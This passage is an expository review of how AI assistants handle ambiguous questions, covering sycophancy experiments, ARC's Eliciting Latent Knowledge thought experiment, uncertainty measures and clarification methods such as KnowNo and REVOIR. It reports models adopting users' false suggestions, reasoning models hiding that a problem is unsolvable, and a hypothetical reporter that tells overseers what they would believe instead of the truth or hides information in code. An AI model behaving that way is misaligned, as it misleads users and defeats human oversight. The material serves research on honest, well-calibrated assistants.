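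Here the purpose of the question matters more than its wording. Someone who plans to watch everything wants the bonus episode included, while someone checking a broadcast schedule doesn't. If the system doesn't know the purpose, it can answer "25, or 26 with the bonus episode", which serves both people and adds only a few words.

Precision is harder to cover this way. Someone who asks where fighting happened in the First World War might want a continent, a front or a list of battles. Su and Cardie found that the level of detail came up much less often in models' explanations of why a question was ambiguous than in people's, while shared names came up more often. An answer at the wrong level can also be true, so a fact-checker would pass "In Europe" even though it doesn't help someone drawing a map of the battles.

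A less precise answer is sometimes better. "November 2001" is correct for both the premiere and the general release of the Harry Potter film, and is enough to settle an argument about the year. Someone writing a day-by-day history of the film would need both dates.

Conventions can even make an outdated answer the right one. Someone stuck on the crossword clue "ninth planet (5)" needs the answer "Pluto", not a reminder that astronomers stopped counting Pluto as a planet in 2006.

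### When the person expects a wrong answer

Most people who ask whether Sydney is the capital of Australia expect to hear "yes" but want to know the capital. A system that agrees with them is being sycophantic. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026), following earlier research, defines sycophancy as matching an answer to a user's stated or inferred beliefs even when those beliefs are illogical or false.

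A common test for sycophancy is to ask a model a question, push back on its answer and count how often the answer changes. But a model that was only guessing has good reason to change its answer, and *It's Not Always Sycophancy* argues that some apparent sycophancy reflects such uncertainty. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) uses a stricter measure, counting only questions that a model answers correctly both before and after the options swap places, and then checking whether a user's wrong opinion changes the answer.

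*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested two versions each of GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 on multiple-choice questions. When the user suggested an answer other than the model's own, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time and Claude Opus 5 21%. Half of the suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong, so these are not error rates. When the same suggestions came from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook or an expert, the rates were 98% and 27%. Opus 5 was much harder to mislead than Sonnet 5, but it also rejected many correct suggestions.

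How far should a suggestion move a system? If there are only two possible answers, and the source's mistakes are unrelated to the system's own, Bayes' rule gives

new odds = old odds × (chance the source is wrong / chance the source is right)

Suppose the system is 90% sure of its answer (odds of 9 to 1) and the user prefers the other answer. If users are right about such questions 70% of the time, the odds fall to 9 × 0.3/0.7, or about 3.9 to 1. The system should keep its answer but be only 79% sure of it. If the other answer comes instead from a reference book that is right 95% of the time, the odds fall to about 0.5 to 1 and the system should switch.

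The models in the test correctly gave more weight to sources with a better stated record, but they gave too much weight to a user's unsupported opinion. Surprisingly, when Shapira and colleagues told the models that only an independent fact-checker would read their replies, they followed the user's wrong suggestions about as often as before. Training on people's approval may still have created this habit, but it didn't seem to depend on whether the user would read the reply.

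Sycophancy is hard to remove without side effects. Instructions to resist the user's opinion also made models less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. In two small open models, researchers found 1,000 internal weights that supported sycophancy and set them to zero. The models then gave in to users less often, but they also learned less from experts and reference works, even when those sources were right.

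Most of the harm from a sycophantic answer falls on the person asking. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) summarizes research in which such answers made people more confident in their views without necessarily bringing them closer to the truth. Someone who vaguely thought Sydney was the capital of Australia may come away certain of it.

### Reporting the truth or predicting the checker

Researchers can measure sycophancy on questions about capital cities because they know the right answers. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers what happens when nobody checking a system's answers can tell whether an answer is right. The report, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organization, is built around a thought experiment.

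An AI system guards a diamond in a vault, using machinery too complicated for its owners to follow. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system carries out the actions whose forecast footage looks best to people. But the footage would look just as good if a thief took the diamond and made the camera show a false picture. The predictor's internal calculations would have to account for the tampering to forecast that footage correctly. The owners want this information, so they train another part, the reporter, to read the calculations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

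People can train the reporter only on cases where they are confident of the answer. Two very different reporters would answer all of those cases correctly. A "direct translator" puts the predictor's inferences into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage and gives that as its answer.

| What happens | What people believe | Direct translator | Human simulator |
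|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in the vault | It is there | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in full view | It is gone | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and fakes the picture | It is there | "No" | "Yes" |

The owners can collect training data from cases like the first two rows, but no number of these examples will distinguish the reporters. Cases like the third row would favor the wrong one, the human simulator. If people were fooled in 100 of 10,000 training cases, their labels would count the direct translator as wrong in those 100 cases and the human simulator as wrong in none.

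The same worry applies to a language model trained on answers that people have checked. Christiano and colleagues write that as models become more capable and harder to understand, it will be less clear whether their output reflects their own computation or predicts what a person would say. The distinction makes no difference on questions the checkers understand.

To look for a solution, they play a game in which one side proposes a training method and the other tries to imagine a situation where it fails. Their first proposals aim at better data:

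1. Someone runs the vault, tries to fool the other people watching, and then labels the cases. This person knows what they did, so a simulator of an ordinary viewer would get some answers wrong. But the reporter could instead simulate a very thorough viewer who thinks of every trick a person might use. It would still miss a trick that relied on physics nobody understands.
2. AI assistants help people understand more, so that they can label harder cases. However, training assistants to explain everything the predictor has learned might take far more computing power than training the predictor did.
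3. People adopt whatever description of the world makes the best predictions, even if a learning algorithm found it. That description might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond, in which case they couldn't use it to say where the diamond was.

Other proposals leave the data alone and penalize features that a human simulator would be likely to have.

| The penalty is for... | Why it should help | How a human simulator could still win |
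|---|---|---|
| Complexity | A simulator must contain a whole model of how people reason | If the predictor is large and strange enough, translating it is more complex still |
| Computing time | A translator can reuse work the predictor has already done | Simulating a person well enough to pass the training may be cheap |
| Using results from late in the predictor's calculations | A simulator needs the finished footage, while a translator can stop once it finds the theft | A thief may fix the camera first and steal only if nobody will notice, so what people will believe is clear before the theft is |
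| Working with many different predictors | A simulator needs only the footage, which any predictor supplies | It could recognize the predictor it trained with and give nonsense answers for any other |
| Inconsistency between similar cases | A simulator reports tampering only where people could see it | It could learn to look consistent as well |

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then held a public contest. According to its *ELK prize results*, 32 of the 197 proposals won prizes. One proposal was to reward a reporter for answers that help another AI system with some task, since true information should be more useful than a simulation of human beliefs. But the reporter could pass on information in code, through its choice of phrasing or its answers about things nobody can check, such as events on the far side of the moon.

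Another proposal uses the example of a thief who puts a screen in front of the camera, a little faster each time. A human simulator would say the diamond was gone until the screen went up too fast for the camera to catch, and then suddenly say it was safe. The proposal would penalize such jumps. The objection is that the predictor might store its information as something like sentences, where adding the word "not" is a tiny change that reverses the meaning, so a truthful reporter's answers would jump as well.

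ARC rejected each of these methods because it could describe a situation where the method would fail, though some of those situations may never arise. Christiano and colleagues thought that penalties on computing time and inconsistency might still lead to progress, and Christiano estimated a roughly 50% chance that some method works in every case. The argument shows that a perfect record on questions people can check is weak evidence about the answers they can't check, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces human simulators.

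### What each kind of reply costs

The system can reply to an ordinary ambiguous question in several ways. The table shows them for the question "Who played Annie?"

| Reply | Example | Cost to the questioner |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | "Quvenzhané Wallis." | Almost no reading, but possibly the wrong name with nothing to show it |
| A stated assumption | "In the 2014 film, Quvenzhané Wallis." | A few more words, and another message if they meant a different film |
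| Several conditional answers | "Aileen Quinn in 1982, Alicia Morton in 1999, Quvenzhané Wallis in 2014." | More reading, which grows with the number of possibilities |
| A question | "Do you mean the 1982, 1999 or 2014 film?" | A delay and a reply before they learn anything |
| Abstention | "I can't tell which Annie you mean." | No answer, and the work of finding out what to add |

In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model that gives a single answer misses what the user meant. On 1,832 AmbigQA questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash's answer was right under at least one reading 75.6% of the time, but right under a randomly chosen reading, which stood for the user's meaning, only 59.1% of the time. For about one question in six, it correctly answered a question the user hadn't asked. The real share is probably lower, because real users mean the likelier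 reading more often than random selection would pick it.

When Gemini received the more specific version of each question, its accuracy rose to 68.7%. The smaller Qwen3-8B improved only from 33.1% to 33.7% with the same change. It couldn't correctly answer most of the other readings, so a clarifying question from it would usually waste the user's time.

Min and colleagues prefer to give every answer, because the person gets a complete reply at once. This works for the three Annies but not for "Who was the president?", which doesn't specify a country or year. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) proposes asking a clarifying question instead, and provides one for each of 5,653 ambiguous questions.

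*Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) contrasts general requests for more detail with questions that offer a choice between definite readings. The second kind is easier to answer. If a user types only "Who won?", the system can do little more than ask what they mean. If a user asks about Annie, the system can list the films, and the user only has to pick one.

A single reply is often enough to resolve the ambiguity. *AQuA* (2026) tested two small models on 100 highly ambiguous questions about images. Given one hint per question, the models answered 80% and 73% correctly. However, GPT-5 wrote those hints to be helpful, and a hurried user might be less clear.

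Stating an assumption avoids the delay but relies on the person to notice a mistake. Poelitz and colleagues tested this with 210 people, who read a model's messages about its puzzle moves. In most versions of the test, they couldn't see the piece the model had chosen. With the model's usual short messages, they accepted 78% of wrong choices. When the messages described the chosen piece precisely and expressed doubt about the wrong choices, they accepted 36% of wrong choices and 74% of right ones.

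The researchers knew which choices were wrong and added the doubts themselves. Placing the doubts according to the model's uncertainty could do more harm than good, because its uncertainty was a poor guide to its mistakes. Precise descriptions alone also helped, though less. They are practical because a system can write "in the 2014 film" every time, without having to know when it has picked the wrong one.

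None of this helps much with a question about the capital of Australia. The question is clear, so the system has no reason to list answers for different intentions or ask what the person meant. It should say that the capital is Canberra and mention that Sydney is the largest city, since that may be the source of the confusion. If it is less sure of its facts, it can say how sure it is and where the person could check.

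Declining to answer hurts the person most when the system could have helped, but it is better than confidently making up an answer. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) combined 20 sets of questions to test whether models hold back when they shouldn't give a definite answer. The test covers six reasons to hold back: the answer is unknown, the question rests on a false premise, the model's information may be out of date, the answer is a matter of opinion, the context lacks a necessary fact, or the user's intention is unclear. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) notes that the test also includes answerable questions, so a model can't do well by declining everything.

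The 20 models tested, which included GPT-4o and o1, often answered when they shouldn't have, and larger models did little better than small ones. Extra training in reasoning made this worse. Two models with such training abstained 24% less on average than the models they came from, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their written reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally recognized that a problem had no solution but did not say so. Newer models may do better, so these results are mainly a reason to test them.

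An abstention score doesn't measure how useful a reply is. Kirichenko and colleagues count anything short of a definite answer as abstention, including a caveat, a partial answer or a clarifying question. In one of their examples, a vet has prescribed a dog 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram of body weight, and the owner asks how much to give without saying what the dog weighs. Saying "I don't know", asking for the dog's weight, and telling the owner to multiply the weight in kilograms by five would all count as abstention, but only the last gives the owner what they need without another message.

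## Deciding whether to ask or to act

The dog's owner can use a formula for the dose because they only have to do the multiplication. But an assistant told to "clear out the old files" can't delete them conditionally, so it has to act on one reading or ask first. Uncertainty alone isn't enough reason to ask, because some mistakes do less harm than the interruption.

### Doubt about the world and doubt about the user

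The assistant may not know whether a file has a second copy or whether a script still reads it, but it can check. It may also not know whether the person wants an archive, and only the person can answer that. Researchers call a lack of knowledge about the world epistemic uncertainty. They call uncertainty that comes from randomness aleatoric, and they often count ambiguity in a request as aleatoric too.

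Zhang and Choi point out in *Clarify When Necessary* (2023) that a clarifying question helps most when the system is unsure what the user means but has little doubt about the facts.

Looking first can make a question unnecessary. If every old file in the folder turns out to be a cache, the three readings lead to nearly the same result. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) describes a robot that hears "place the bowl in the microwave" and sees a metal bowl and a plastic one. The instruction fits either bowl, but a robot that knows metal is unsafe in a microwave has a good reason to choose the plastic one.

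### Sampling answers to measure doubt

A language model's doubt is not directly visible, but a system can estimate it by having the model answer several times and checking whether the answers differ. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, group the answers that mean the same thing and compute

semantic entropy = −(the sum of p(c) × ln p(c) over every group c)

where p(c) is the probability of giving an answer from that group. The result is 0 if all the answers agree, and rises as they spread over more groups. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" 50% of the time, "Rome" 40% and "London" 10%. The entropy is 0.94. If the 40% answer is "It's Paris" instead, it joins the first group and the entropy falls to 0.33. To decide whether two answers belong together, a smaller model checks whether each implies the other. This check matched human labels about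 93% of the time on one set of questions and 96% on another.

*Semantic entropy* can't show why the answers differ. Asked who played Annie, a model may name three actresses because there are three films or because it is guessing, and *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) criticizes the measure for mixing the two. Zhang and Choi's method, INTENT-SIM, samples the user's side of the conversation instead:

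1. The model writes one clarifying question about the request.
2. It plays the user and answers that question ten times, with some randomness.
3. A smaller model groups the answers that mean the same thing.
4. The entropy of these groups is the estimate of doubt about the user.

When asked "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?", the model asked whether the user meant awards won or nominations. Of the simulated answers, 80% said awards won and 20% nominations, an entropy of 0.50. For a request to translate "There, on the trunk", 60% of the simulated users meant part of a car and 40% a storage chest, an entropy of 0.67.

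Zhang and Choi let each method choose a fixed share of requests to clarify, then measured how much of the possible improvement it achieved. Clarifying a random 10% of requests should achieve about 10% of that improvement. When INTENT-SIM chose the 10%, it achieved 17% with GPT-3 on ambiguous questions, the same as semantic entropy, and 24% with a Llama 2 model on judging whether one sentence follows from another. INTENT-SIM was the best method at spotting which requests would benefit from clarification in four of six combinations of model and task, but its scores ranged only from 0.50 to 0.63, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

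Asking when sampled answers disagree has also done little for a much newer model, GPT-5.4. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had the model talk to a simulated user who had one particular reading of the request in mind. They made the model ask a question when the entropy of eight sampled answers exceeded 0.5, and counted a conversation as clean if the model made no wrong assumption and asked no repeated or irrelevant question. On AmbigQA, 29.6% of conversations were clean with this method, compared with 31.8% with no method. On tests with database queries and charts, the difference was under one percentage point.

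Telling GPT-5.4 to ask whenever it noticed an ambiguity cut wrong assumptions on AmbigQA from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation, but repeated questions rose from 0.12 to 1.83 and accuracy fell by almost four points. A prompt that Dutta and colleagues refined using records of earlier mistakes did better, with 39.5% of conversations clean.

Other researchers are trying to separate the two kinds of doubt more directly. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) estimates the doubt that comes from the request. Its estimates tended to be higher for ambiguous requests, though the difference was clearer in some models than in others. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that uncertainty scores are better at predicting wrong answers when it is known whether the question is ambiguous. That method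 needs training questions that people have labelled as ambiguous or clear.

### A threshold with a guarantee

Any such measure needs a cut-off, and 0.5 is an arbitrary one. In 2023, Ren and colleagues proposed KnowNo, which sets the cut-off from past cases using a statistical method called conformal prediction. A language model suggests four possible next steps for a robot, the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a confidence score. The cut-off is meant to mark how low a score must be before the robot can safely ignore that option.

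To set a cut-off for the model's confidence, the researchers collected 400 situations in which they knew the right option and recorded the model's confidence in that option. If they want the robot to succeed 85% of the time, then in the basic version of the method they rank the 400 scores from highest to lowest and use the 341st as the cut-off. In a new situation of the same kind, the right option's score is equally likely to fall at any of the 401 places in that ranking, so the chance that it meets the cut-off is at least 341/401, or just over 85%.

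If only one option passes the cut-off, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose. The method works even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated, because a worse model leads to more questions. In a test with kitchen tasks, the robot asked for help in 67% of cases with Google's PaLM 2 and in 86% with GPT-3.5, which had a bias towards the options labelled D and E. With PaLM 2, it chose a correct plan 87% of the time, compared with 62% when it never asked.

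The guarantee holds only if new situations resemble the 400 old ones, the person answers correctly, and the robot makes no mistakes in seeing the objects or carrying out its plan. An AI system working in someone's project folder would rarely have 400 similar folders whose owners had said what they wanted.

Even where the guarantee holds, it counts every failure equally, so a fire in the microwave counts the same as an apple in the wrong bin. In the folder example, the earlier calculation gave a probability of 25% to deleting only temporary files, 30% to archiving and 45% to deleting everything over a year old. All three readings pass a 20% cut-off, so the assistant asks, but only the last passes a 35% cut-off, so the assistant deletes the files without asking.

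### What the mistakes cost

Whether that is reasonable depends on what happens if the assistant is wrong. Suppose the person values getting exactly what they wanted at 10 and losing files they wanted to keep at −100. The other payoffs in the table are milder because an archive or a half-finished clean-up is only a nuisance. Each expected value is the sum of the three payoffs, weighted by their probabilities.

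| Action | If they meant temporary files only (25%) | If they meant an archive (30%) | If they meant delete everything old (45%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete everything old | −100 | −100 | 10 | −50.5 |
| Archive everything old | −2 | 10 | 6 | 5.2 |
| Delete temporary files only | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4.0 |

The most likely reading leads to the worst action. Archiving is the best action, even though the person probably didn't ask for it, because it is never far from what they wanted. This would hold even if the loss from a wrong deletion were 0 instead of 100, because deleting everything would still be worth only 4.5.

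If the assistant could learn exactly what the person meant, it would always earn 10. A question that settles the matter is therefore worth 10 − 5.2 = 4.8, and the assistant should ask it if the burden on the person is less than that. The size of the disaster doesn't affect the question's value. Without asking, the assistant would make an archive rather than risk the deletion, so the question doesn't prevent a disaster.

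### Three rules for asking

An assistant following a threshold rule would also ask here, because the entropy of its belief is 1.07 and the maximum for three readings is 1.10. But it would also ask if it were equally unsure which of three names to give the archive. The rule also fails when the assistant is fairly confident. Suppose it is 95% sure the person wants everything deleted, with the rest split evenly. The entropy is only 0.23, so with a threshold of 0.5 the assistant would delete the files. Deleting is worth 4.5 on average, while archiving is worth 5.9. With these payoffs, the assistant should be more than 96% sure before it deletes anything without asking.

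Another rule is to ask the question with the highest expected information gain, which is the average fall in entropy once the user answers. A third is to ask when the value of information exceeds the cost:

value of information = average value of the best action after the answer − value of the best action now

The table compares four questions the assistant could ask, assuming that the person answers truthfully.

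| Question | Expected information gain | Average value after the answer | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you want everything old deleted?" | 0.69 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| "Do you want an archive?" | 0.61 | 6.4 | 1.2 |
| "Do you want only the temporary files deleted?" | 0.56 | 8.2 | 3.0 |
| "Only temporary files, an archive, or delete everything?" | 1.07 | 10 | 4.8 |

Among the yes-or-no questions, the one about temporary files gives the least information but is the most useful. If the person says no, the assistant can make an archive, which suits both remaining readings fairly well, whereas a no to deleting everything leaves readings that call for different actions. The question about deleting everything has the highest information gain because it splits the probabilities most evenly, but information gain doesn't take into account what the assistant would do with the answer.

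The full question is better than all of them here, and it takes only a few more words. With twenty possible readings, the full question would be too long to read, so the assistant would have to choose which distinctions to ask about.

### When the person can correct the result

The calculation changes if the person can undo a mistake. Suppose the assistant makes an archive, and there is a 70% chance that the person wanted something else. In that case they can say so, which lowers the value of the outcome by *k* but loses nothing else. Acting first is then worth 10 − 0.7*k*. If asking a question lowers the value by *c*, asking first is worth 10 − *c*, so it is better only if *c* is below 0.7*k*. For example, if *k* is 2, *c* has to be below 1.4.

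This assumes that the person notices mistakes. In the puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues, people who saw a model's usual short messages accepted 78% of its wrong choices. If the folder's owner missed mistakes at that rate and a correction reduced the value by 2, archiving first would be worth about 5.9. Asking would then be better unless it reduced the value by more than about 4. An assistant that relies on corrections should therefore state clearly what it did and how to reverse it.

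### REVOIR

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to language models. Its method, REVOIR, builds on assistance games, mathematical models in which a person and a machine share a reward function that only the person knows. On each of the assistant's turns, REVOIR goes through four steps. In these steps, θ is a possible intention and *b*(θ) is the probability the system gives it.

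1. **Update the belief.** After each message from the user, the system should set

   new b(θ) ∝ old b(θ) × P(message | conversation so far, θ)

For questions, a language model lists five possible intentions and rates from 0 to 10 how well each fits the conversation. The system scales the ratings so that they add up to 1.

2. **Work out the value of acting.** For an action *a*,

   V(act) = the sum of b(θ) × G(a, θ) over every θ, minus the cost of a

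   where G(a, θ) is the model's estimate of how well the action would serve someone with that intention. If the user can correct the result, the system adds the expected value of acting again after a correction, minus the cost of making it.

3. **Work out the value of asking.** The system writes several possible questions. For each one, it imagines how a user with each intention would answer, updates its belief, and estimates how well it could then act:

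   V(ask) = average V(act) after the answer − cost of the question − cost of the answer

4. **Compare them.** The system asks if V(ask) is higher than V(act), and otherwise acts.

For the folder, V(act) would be 5.2 and V(ask) would be 10 minus the costs. The real calculation takes more work because the system has to imagine 25 answers, one for each pairing of five questions with five intentions. On ambiguous questions, REVOIR used roughly 11,000 to 21,000 tokens (pieces of words) per conversation with a small Llama model, compared with 2,600 for ReAct, a standard method that reasons before each step.

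### How well it worked

The clearest results come from ADAPT, a text-based simulation of household cooking tasks. For example, a simulated user might ask for an omelette without mentioning that they prefer non-dairy milk or want drinks before food. The score is the share of these unstated preferences that the finished meal satisfies. The table gives results for users whose preferences were new to all the methods. Each method used the same Llama 3.1 model.

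| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Fine-tuned to ask useful questions | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always asks | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR, with examples of other users' preferences | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Knows the preferences from the start | 65.5% | 0 |

For users whose preferences were among the examples, REVOIR scored 58.8%, compared with 44.1% for the fine-tuned model. It asked roughly a fifth as many questions as that model in both cases.

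REVOIR's performance depends on how well it estimates preferences as well as on its rule for asking, which helps little when those estimates are poor. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues removed the examples and had the system track complete sets of preferences, REVOIR scored between 33% and 36%, about the same as ReAct. When it instead kept a separate probability for each preference, it scored about 50% without examples.

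On ambiguous questions, the differences in accuracy were small. With a small Llama model and the largest allowance for long messages, REVOIR scored 0.55 out of 1 after 5.6 questions. A version that maximized information gain scored 0.54 after 9.1 questions, and ReAct scored the same after 3.8. Answering immediately scored 0.49. A system that had seen the right answer and only had to rephrase it scored 0.62, so there was little room for improvement.

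REVOIR's advantage was larger when the simulated user could correct a wrong answer. With the same allowance, it asked 2.6 questions instead of 5.6, and the user made 1.3 corrections. The information-gain version asked 8.5 questions and needed 1.7 corrections, so it took more of the user's time than when no correction was possible. A threshold rule asked 9.9 questions, up from 3.9, and needed two corrections.

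When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5.4-mini under ReAct, it asked fewer clarifying questions, and above the "low" setting it asked very few. Other reasoning models showed a similar trend. The model seemed to use the extra reasoning to compose a better answer to the user's question as it already understood it.

One result went against REVOIR. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did better by answering immediately than with any of the methods for asking, because it listed several possibilities. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it named actors from four versions. The scoring didn't penalize length, so the result may overstate how useful such lists are. Still, a system that only compares giving one answer with asking one question can miss the option of covering several readings in one answer.

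All the users in these tests were language models. Nine people checked some of the conversations about ambiguous questions and agreed with the simulated user 72 times out of 89 on whether an answer was good enough. But when the simulated user rejected an answer, people agreed only 8 times out of 18. Real users may be easier to satisfy. If so, they would make fewer corrections, and asking them questions would be less useful.

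### Scoring a whole conversation

RegretBench, a test from 2026, includes the cost of questions in its score. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, define the reward for a conversation as

reward = 1 if the system found the right meaning (otherwise 0) − cost of what it wrote − penalties

The system is penalized for things like asking irrelevant questions or asking again once the meaning is clear. Regret is a reference planner's reward minus the system's reward. The planner has a list of the possible meanings and the details that distinguish them, while the system sees only the conversation.

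| Model | Found the right meaning | Questioning turns | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.4 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.2 | 0.66 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.1 | 0.44 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.1 | −4.24 |

GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout found the right meaning almost equally often, but Scout needed nearly twice as many turns. K2-Think V2's negative reward is a weaker measure of its questions, because the reward includes a penalty that depends on how many tokens a system produces. K2-Think's penalty was 40 times GPT-4.1's for about 3.4 times as many turns, so most of its negative reward comes from how much it wrote per turn.

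Ta and colleagues also scale regret so that a score of 0 means doing as well as the planner and a score of 1 means doing no better than the best immediate answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score, 0.56, so it gained a little under half of the possible improvement from asking good questions. The test may overstate that improvement, because it treats every meaning as equally likely and leaves out requests where one meaning is much more likely than the others, whereas in real use the obvious guess is right more often.

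When the simulated user gave contradictory answers, Qwen 3.5 Flash went from 1.1 questioning turns to 2.3 and still found the right meaning less often. Llama 4 Maverick went from 1.6 turns to 2.5 but was right almost as often as before. A rule that assumes clear answers will overestimate how useful it is to question people who answer vaguely.

### Information gain for agents that use tools

Information gain is a better guide when knowing the goal is most of the task. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, used it to train a small model that asks questions on behalf of an agent handling customer requests for a shop or an airline. After the agent uses a tool, such as one that looks up an order, the small model decides whether to ask the customer something. Its reward is

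(ln P(true goal | conversation, question, answer) − ln P(true goal | conversation)) / length of the goal

Not asking scores 0. A question scores higher only if the answer raises the probability the model assigns to the customer's true goal, so a distracting question can score below 0.

Across five different agents, the small trained model raised the share of tasks completed from 23.6% to 27.3%, asking 1.2 questions per task. An untrained model more than four times as large asked 2.6 questions per task, and completion fell slightly, to 23.0%. The small model's gain was larger on the airline tasks, but there were only 50 of them. When Deng and colleagues varied how many questions the small model could ask, success peaked at a moderate limit and then levelled off or fell, perhaps because unneeded questions and answers distracted the agent.

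Calculating the reward requires knowing the true goal. Researchers know it in a simulation, but nobody has written it down for a real customer. The reward also treats all information about the goal alike. If a customer wants a refund on a blue shirt, learning the colour may raise the probability of the goal as much as learning that they want a refund, even if the order contains only one shirt and the colour isn't needed to identify it.

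### Numbers the system has to make up

All these calculations need a list of possible readings, a probability for each and some penalties, and a system usually has to invent them. The folder example shows that rough probabilities can be good enough to decide whether to ask, even when they are not good enough to decide what to do. With the probabilities from before the request (50%, 30% and 20%), the best action is to delete only the temporary files, and a full answer is worth 4.0. With the averaged probabilities for a speaker who may have chosen their words carelessly (37.5%, 30% and 32.5%), a full answer is worth 5.0, compared with 4.8 under the original probabilities. The best action changes, but in all three cases the assistant should ask if the penalty for asking is below 4.

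Ratings out of ten can also make a clear instruction look uncertain. Suppose the person has written "delete everything over a year old, including the contract, and don't keep copies". A model might rate full deletion 10 and the other two readings 1 each. Dividing by the total gives full deletion a probability of only 83%, although Bayes' rule put it above 99%. At 83%, deleting the files has a negative expected value, so the assistant would ask again or make the archive that the person had just refused. The ratings need to allow for near-certainty so that the assistant can act on clear instructions.

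A reading that isn't on the system's list has a probability of zero, so asking about it never appears worthwhile. For example, "clear out" might have meant moving the old files to a colleague's drive, when the list included only deleting and archiving them. KnowNo handles this with its fifth option. REVOIR can add new readings after each reply, but only if the reply suggests them, and a person offered a choice between deleting and archiving may just pick whichever is closer to what they meant. Adding "or something else?" to the question lets them give a different answer.

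REVOIR also looks only one question ahead. Suppose the assistant could safely delete everything if it knew that both the contract and the dataset had copies elsewhere. Learning about only one of them wouldn't change what it should do, so each question looks worthless by itself, even though the two answers together could show that deleting everything is safe. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Looking further ahead would multiply the number of possible conversations to consider. Here, the assistant could ask both questions in one message or search for the copies itself.

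The burden a question places on the user may be the hardest number to estimate. REVOIR measures it in words when it answers questions. In one setting, the assistant could write 100 words and the user 50 without penalty, and anything longer counted against the question. But the same ten words burden someone in a meeting much more than someone watching the screen. If the person with the folder starts the job and goes to bed, a question will leave the disk full until morning. If that burden exceeds 4.8, the assistant should make the archive and tell them in the morning what it moved.

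## Training a system to ask useful questions

REVOIR estimates the value of a question before each reply but leaves the language model unchanged. Developers can instead train the model to ask good questions. Ordinary preference training tends to teach models to answer immediately, so developers have to counter that bias.

### Why a question loses to an answer

Annotators usually read a conversation and compare possible next replies. Suppose someone asks how to clear out old files. One reply gives a working command that deletes them, while another asks whether the person wants to delete or archive them. An annotator who assumes the person meant deletion will prefer the command because it completes the task. The question might lead to a better result one message later, but the annotator never sees that message. Training on such choices will therefore make the system ask fewer questions.

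Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) offer this explanation as speculation in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, but other evidence fits it. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) cites a study that linked preference training to fewer follow-up questions. In an example from *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025), a user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplied code immediately, but the code also removed punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't requested. Another reply first asked what the user needed. A language model that judged the helpfulness of each reply in isolation rated the code higher, even though it was wrong.

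### Judging a reply by what follows

The remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose is to continue the conversation before judging the reply. They used questions for which annotators had already found several answers, and treated each answer as the one a different user wanted:

1. The model writes six possible clarifying questions and one direct answer.
2. A user simulator, a language model that plays the user and is told what the user wants, replies to each question on behalf of each user.
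3. The system answers each user in light of their reply.
4. Each question or direct answer is scored by the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted. If a question and the direct answer tie, the direct answer wins.

Three users ask "Who played Annie?", each about a different film. Answering "Quvenzhané Wallis", who starred in the 2014 film, satisfies one of them and scores 1/3. Asking which film they mean scores 1 if the system then names the right actress for each. If it knows only the 2014 cast, asking also scores 1/3, and the direct answer is preferred. The training therefore favours questions whose answers the system can use.

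Zhang and colleagues tested three small models on AmbigQA. The table gives scores out of 100 that penalize both wrong and missing answers across the simulated users. In the last three columns, the models always ask a question first.

| Model | Answers directly | Learned to ask by imitation | Then trained with an ordinary reward model | Then trained on simulated next turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21.1 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
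| Gemma 7B | 21.1 | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 24.8 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |

The ordinary reward model, trained on judgements of single replies, was poor at identifying useful questions, and using it slightly lowered Llama 3's score. Looking one exchange ahead helped all three models. However, asking for clarification also raised scores on questions with only one answer. The simulated users knew the answer they were supposed to want, so their replies may have given hints, although the researchers discarded any reply that contained the answer.

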